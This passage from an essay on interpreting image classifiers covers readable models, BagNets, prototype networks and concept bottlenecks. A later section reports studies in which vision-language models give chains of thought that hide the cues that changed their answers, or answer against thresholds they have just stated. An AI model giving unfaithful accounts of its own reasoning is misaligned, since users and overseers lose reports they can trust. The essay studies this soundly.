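An explanation added afterwards is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are. Even an imitation that gives the same answers may use different information. Rudin gives the example of a program that predicts from age and criminal record whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race, so an imitation based on race could match most of the predictions. Its explanation, "because this person is black", would be false because the original program does not use race.

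Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict rearrest, uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences did about as well. She argues more generally that a limited dataset usually allows many different models of similar accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set. The larger this set, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read.

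Retraining experiments produce many image networks of similar accuracy, which supports the first half of this argument. But Jordan's 60,000 copies of one ResNet are presumably all equally hard to read, so a large set need not contain a readable model. Rudin says only that it "probably" does. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and number of arrests, whereas a single pixel means very little. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and that readable models take more expertise and computation to build.

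In 2020 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton asked whether a cancer patient should be denied an opaque AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate when the human surgeon's rate is 80%. Rudin's suggested rule would allow the AI surgeon, because it bans an opaque model from high-stakes use only when a readable model performs equally well.

Another objection is that replacing a network doesn't explain it. A hospital that switches to a readable classifier will have reasons for its new labels, but still won't know why the old network labelled an earlier scan "malignant". Rudin's proposal also depends on whether anyone can build an image classifier that is readable at every step from the pixels to the label.

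### BagNets: adding up small patches

A ResNet's logit divides exactly among the positions in its final grid, but each position can depend on most of the picture. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, removed this dependence. They shrank many of the filters in a ResNet-50 from 3 by 3 to 1 by 1, so that no unit receives input from an area more than 33 pixels wide. The resulting network, BagNet-33, scores every patch of that size for every class and averages the scores:

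dog logit = average of the patches' dog scores

Each patch's share of the margin is its dog score minus its wolf score, divided by the number of patches. Suppose a photograph has 400 patches, and the 40 that include part of a husky's collar each favour "dog" by 12. They contribute 40 × 12 ÷ 400 = 1.2 to the margin. If the other 360 patches together contribute −0.4, the margin is 0.8. A reader can calculate, without running the network again, that covering the collar with something that favours neither class would lower the margin to −0.4 and change the label to "wolf".

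The correct class was among BagNet-33's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches 17 pixels wide, this fell to 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. VGG-16 reached 90.1% and an ordinary ResNet-50 about 93%. Networks have improved a lot since then. In the 2026 comparison by Kisel and colleagues, EVA-02 was right with one guess about as often as VGG-16 was with five, although EVA-02 was tested on corrected labels and fewer classes.

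The patches are useful for revealing spurious cues. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. BagNet-33 labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith", and the patches that contributed most to this label showed the edges of cut green cucumber.

The patch scorer, however, is still opaque. A patch contains 33 × 33 × 3 = 3,267 numbers, which pass through many layers before they become a score. The explanation for "Granny Smith" shows which patches mattered, but not whether the colour, the curve or something people cannot see produced their scores. Brendel and Bethge acknowledge this limit and use "interpretability" only for the way the network combines evidence from patches.

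The simple sum also limits what the network can recognise, because it ignores how the patches are arranged. Five separate wheels count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle does.

A BagNet might still help explain other networks. When Brendel and Bethge covered the regions of photographs that BagNets ranked highest, ordinary networks' confidence fell more than when they covered regions chosen by several attribution methods, even though those methods had access to the networks themselves. The same parts evidently matter to both kinds of network. But parts of the picture affected one another more in deeper networks, so the sum that explains a BagNet exactly does not explain a ResNet exactly, which is the problem Rudin raised about imitations.

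### Prototype networks: "this looks like that"

Rudin's own answer for images is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built one called ProtoPNet and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. An ordinary convolutional network first turns the picture into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of numbers at each position. ProtoPNet then compares these lists with ten prototypes for each species, such as a typical head or wing:

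similarity = largest value over the grid of log[(d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε)]

Here d is the distance between the list at one position and the prototype's list, and ε is a very small constant that keeps the result finite when d is zero. One sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow, which correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

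Each species' logit is a weighted sum of the picture's similarities to the prototypes. Training pulls every picture towards a prototype of its own species and pushes it away from the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training photograph, so that people can see it. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the explanation included a head with a similarity of 6.499 and a wing with one of 4.392. The network computed the label from these comparisons, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards.

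Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets on six existing networks. The table shows their accuracy on photographs cropped to the bird, as percentages.

| Underlying network | Ordinary version | Prototype version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 |

Adding the logits of three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time. This comparison is generous to the prototype networks, because combining ordinary networks usually improves their accuracy too, and the combined explanation has 30 prototypes per species instead of ten. PIP-Net, a successor that Meike Nauta and colleagues published in 2023, reached about 84% with a single network.

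The weak point is how the network measures similarity. It compares lists of numbers, and Brendel and Bethge warn that two images can have similar lists without sharing anything a person would recognise. Someone who sees two heads side by side may therefore be wrong to assume that the network matched them because of a visible likeness, such as a red crown. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes explaining the prototypes as well, by measuring how much colour, shape and texture affect each similarity.

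In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that deliberately altered pixels, and even ordinary JPEG artefacts, could make ProtoPNet match parts that looked nothing alike. The location it marks can also mislead because, as with class activation maps, a box around the bird's head doesn't prove that only the head affected the match.

### Concept bottlenecks: named attributes first

Instead of example pictures, a network can use attributes with names. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes classifiers of the form

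label = f(g(x))

where g turns the picture x into a short list of scores, such as one for "bone spurs" in an X-ray, and f computes the label from these scores alone. If a doctor sees that the score for bone spurs is wrong, she can correct it and rerun f to see what the label would have been. When f is a weighted sum, the margin also divides exactly among the attributes, which makes it easy to explain why the label was one class rather than another.

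On the same 200 bird species, the most accurate version was about 80% accurate, compared with about 82.5% for an ordinary network. Such networks are expensive to build because the training photographs need labels for the attributes as well as for the class. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes a way to do without the attribute labels, in which CLIP scores the attributes by comparing pictures with words. In 2023 Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues used this approach to build a concept bottleneck for ImageNet. It was about 72% accurate, compared with about 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

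An attribute's score can carry information unrelated to its name, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the only attributes are "pointed ears" and "thick coat", which huskies and wolves both have. With yes-or-no attributes, the network could not tell the two apart. But if g gives huskies 0.95 for pointed ears and wolves 0.85, then f can multiply the score by 20 and subtract 18, which gives +1 for huskies and −1 for wolves. The network would appear to have used the ears, though the difference between 0.95 and 0.85 might come from snow in the images.

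Leakage is most likely when f and g train together, because training strengthens any signal that improves the label. One remedy is to train f separately on people's yes-or-no labels for the attributes. On the birds, this reduced accuracy to about 76%, so some of the original accuracy may have come from leaked information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that an ordinary model only has to make each attribute predictable from its internal number. The paper proposes also requiring the number to be predictable from the attribute, which discourages the network from storing other information in that number.

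Even without leakage, g may detect an attribute in an unexpected way. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used attribution methods to find what in the picture each attribute's score depended on, and found nothing that matched the attribute's meaning. Attribution methods have faults of their own, so this is grounds for suspicion rather than proof. But even if a network labels a picture "dog" because it scored "floppy ears" at 0.9, we still need to explain why it gave that score.

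### Asking the model

Chat models seem to offer an easier way to get reasons, since a user can show one a photograph, ask why it calls the animal a dog, and get an answer about ears and fur. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) distinguishes a chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer, from a justification, which it writes afterwards. A chain of thought can affect the answer because the model computes each new word partly from the words already written. A justification cannot affect the answer, though it could still be accurate.

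One way to test a model's stated reason is to remove what it mentions from the picture. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) describes a program that automates this test. The program extracts the visual details that a model cites, paints each one out of the picture, and asks the model the question again. On 120 questions about photographs, several models often cited details that failed this test.

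The dog's ears may have contributed to the label even if editing them doesn't change it, because the rest of the dog may be enough. A changed label is stronger evidence that the cited detail mattered, provided that the edit didn't damage anything else.

Another test adds a cue that shouldn't matter and checks whether the model mentions it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked models which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. They added cues either to the text, such as a hint that the answer was B, or to the image, such as a thicker box around one of the objects. When a cue changed a model's answer, they used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the chain of thought mentioned the cue's influence.

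Most models' chains of thought almost never mentioned the cue. The exceptions came from models such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, which were trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Even these mentioned image cues less often than text cues. Tests on photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, which are closer to ordinary recognition, supported the general pattern. In many cases, the chain of thought supported the correct answer and then abruptly switched to the other one.

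A model's answers can also contradict a rule it has just given. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) coloured in part of a line drawing and asked models what colour the object was and how much of an object has to be red before it counts as red. In one case, GPT-5-mini gave a threshold of 50% and described an apple as "predominantly white", but still answered "red". For objects with a usual colour, its answers broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases.

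The models could estimate the coloured area accurately, so misjudging the picture doesn't explain this. People's answers didn't match their stated thresholds either, but Nemitz and colleagues attribute that to people overestimating the area. The models followed their rules much better for plain shapes, which have no usual colour. Learned associations with apples therefore seem to have affected the answer, even though the stated rule didn't include them. This effect may not have come from recognising the apple, however, because the question already named it.

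Researchers have proposed several remedies. *CAuSE* (2025) generates the explanation from the classifier's internal activations, so it is at least based on what the classifier computed. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) trains models to use what they detect in an image, because a model can detect something correctly and then ignore or contradict it in its reasoning. Neither guarantees that the stated reason is what determined the label.

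Evidence from language models is more encouraging. Harry Mayne and colleagues argued in 2026 that these models' explanations of their own answers help to predict how they will behave in other cases. But that evidence comes from text tasks, and it may not carry over to pictures, because models are weaker at reporting image cues.

### Does recognition come before the reasoning?

If a chat model recognises a dog before it writes a word, its chain of thought can't be how it recognised the dog. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, provides some indirect evidence. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four versions of a question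 correctly four times each in only 85.8% of the sets.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with these errors than with text and symbolic tasks.

The 73% is partly due to the number of questions that included an image. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%, did. If every question had been equally hard, about 58% of the errors would have come from those questions. Since 73% did, a question with an image produced at least 1.9 times as many errors, on average, as one without (0.73 ÷ 316 compared with 0.27 ÷ 228).

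Reasoning helps only a little, as one would expect if perception came first. If the vectors that the language model receives from the image network don't record which mugs are steaming, the model can't recover that information, however much reasoning it writes.

The vectors may instead contain the information while the language model fails to use it. Nemitz and colleagues cite a 2025 study of simple spatial tasks by Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, who could read the right information from the image network's output but found that it was lost when the language model wrote its answer. Developers may also have trained models to reason mostly on mathematics and code, so the models have had little practice in checking a picture step by step.

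Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong, so the test is a poor guide to how often models fail at ordinary visual tasks. Faisal (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the models also could not run code, so they could not crop or enlarge the picture.

Tools for inspecting a picture more closely don't always help, however. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models such tools for questions about scientific images, but the models often answered incorrectly even after long inspections. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the tools 3.6 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% compared with 59%.

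Most of these errors also have little to do with recognising objects. Rojas reports that 31% of all wrong answers involved positions, directions or paths, and 23% involved counting. To miscount mugs, a model must have more or less recognised them as mugs. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about pictures, attributes 20% of 8,573 failures to mistaking an object, a person or a person's role, which is a broader category than failing to recognise objects.

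Ordinary classifiers are better evidence that recognition doesn't need stated reasoning. EVA-02 and the CLIP-like SigLIP 2 recognise dogs without writing anything, and many chat models use an image network of the same kind as CLIP's, so the image network's vectors probably often determine the label "dog" before the chat model writes its first word. Researchers could test this on a chat model with public weights by keeping the picture fixed and replacing the chain of thought with one that describes a wolf. If the answer is still "dog", the written reasons didn't decide it. The original reasons might still be correct that the ears decided the label, but testing that would require changing the ears in the picture.
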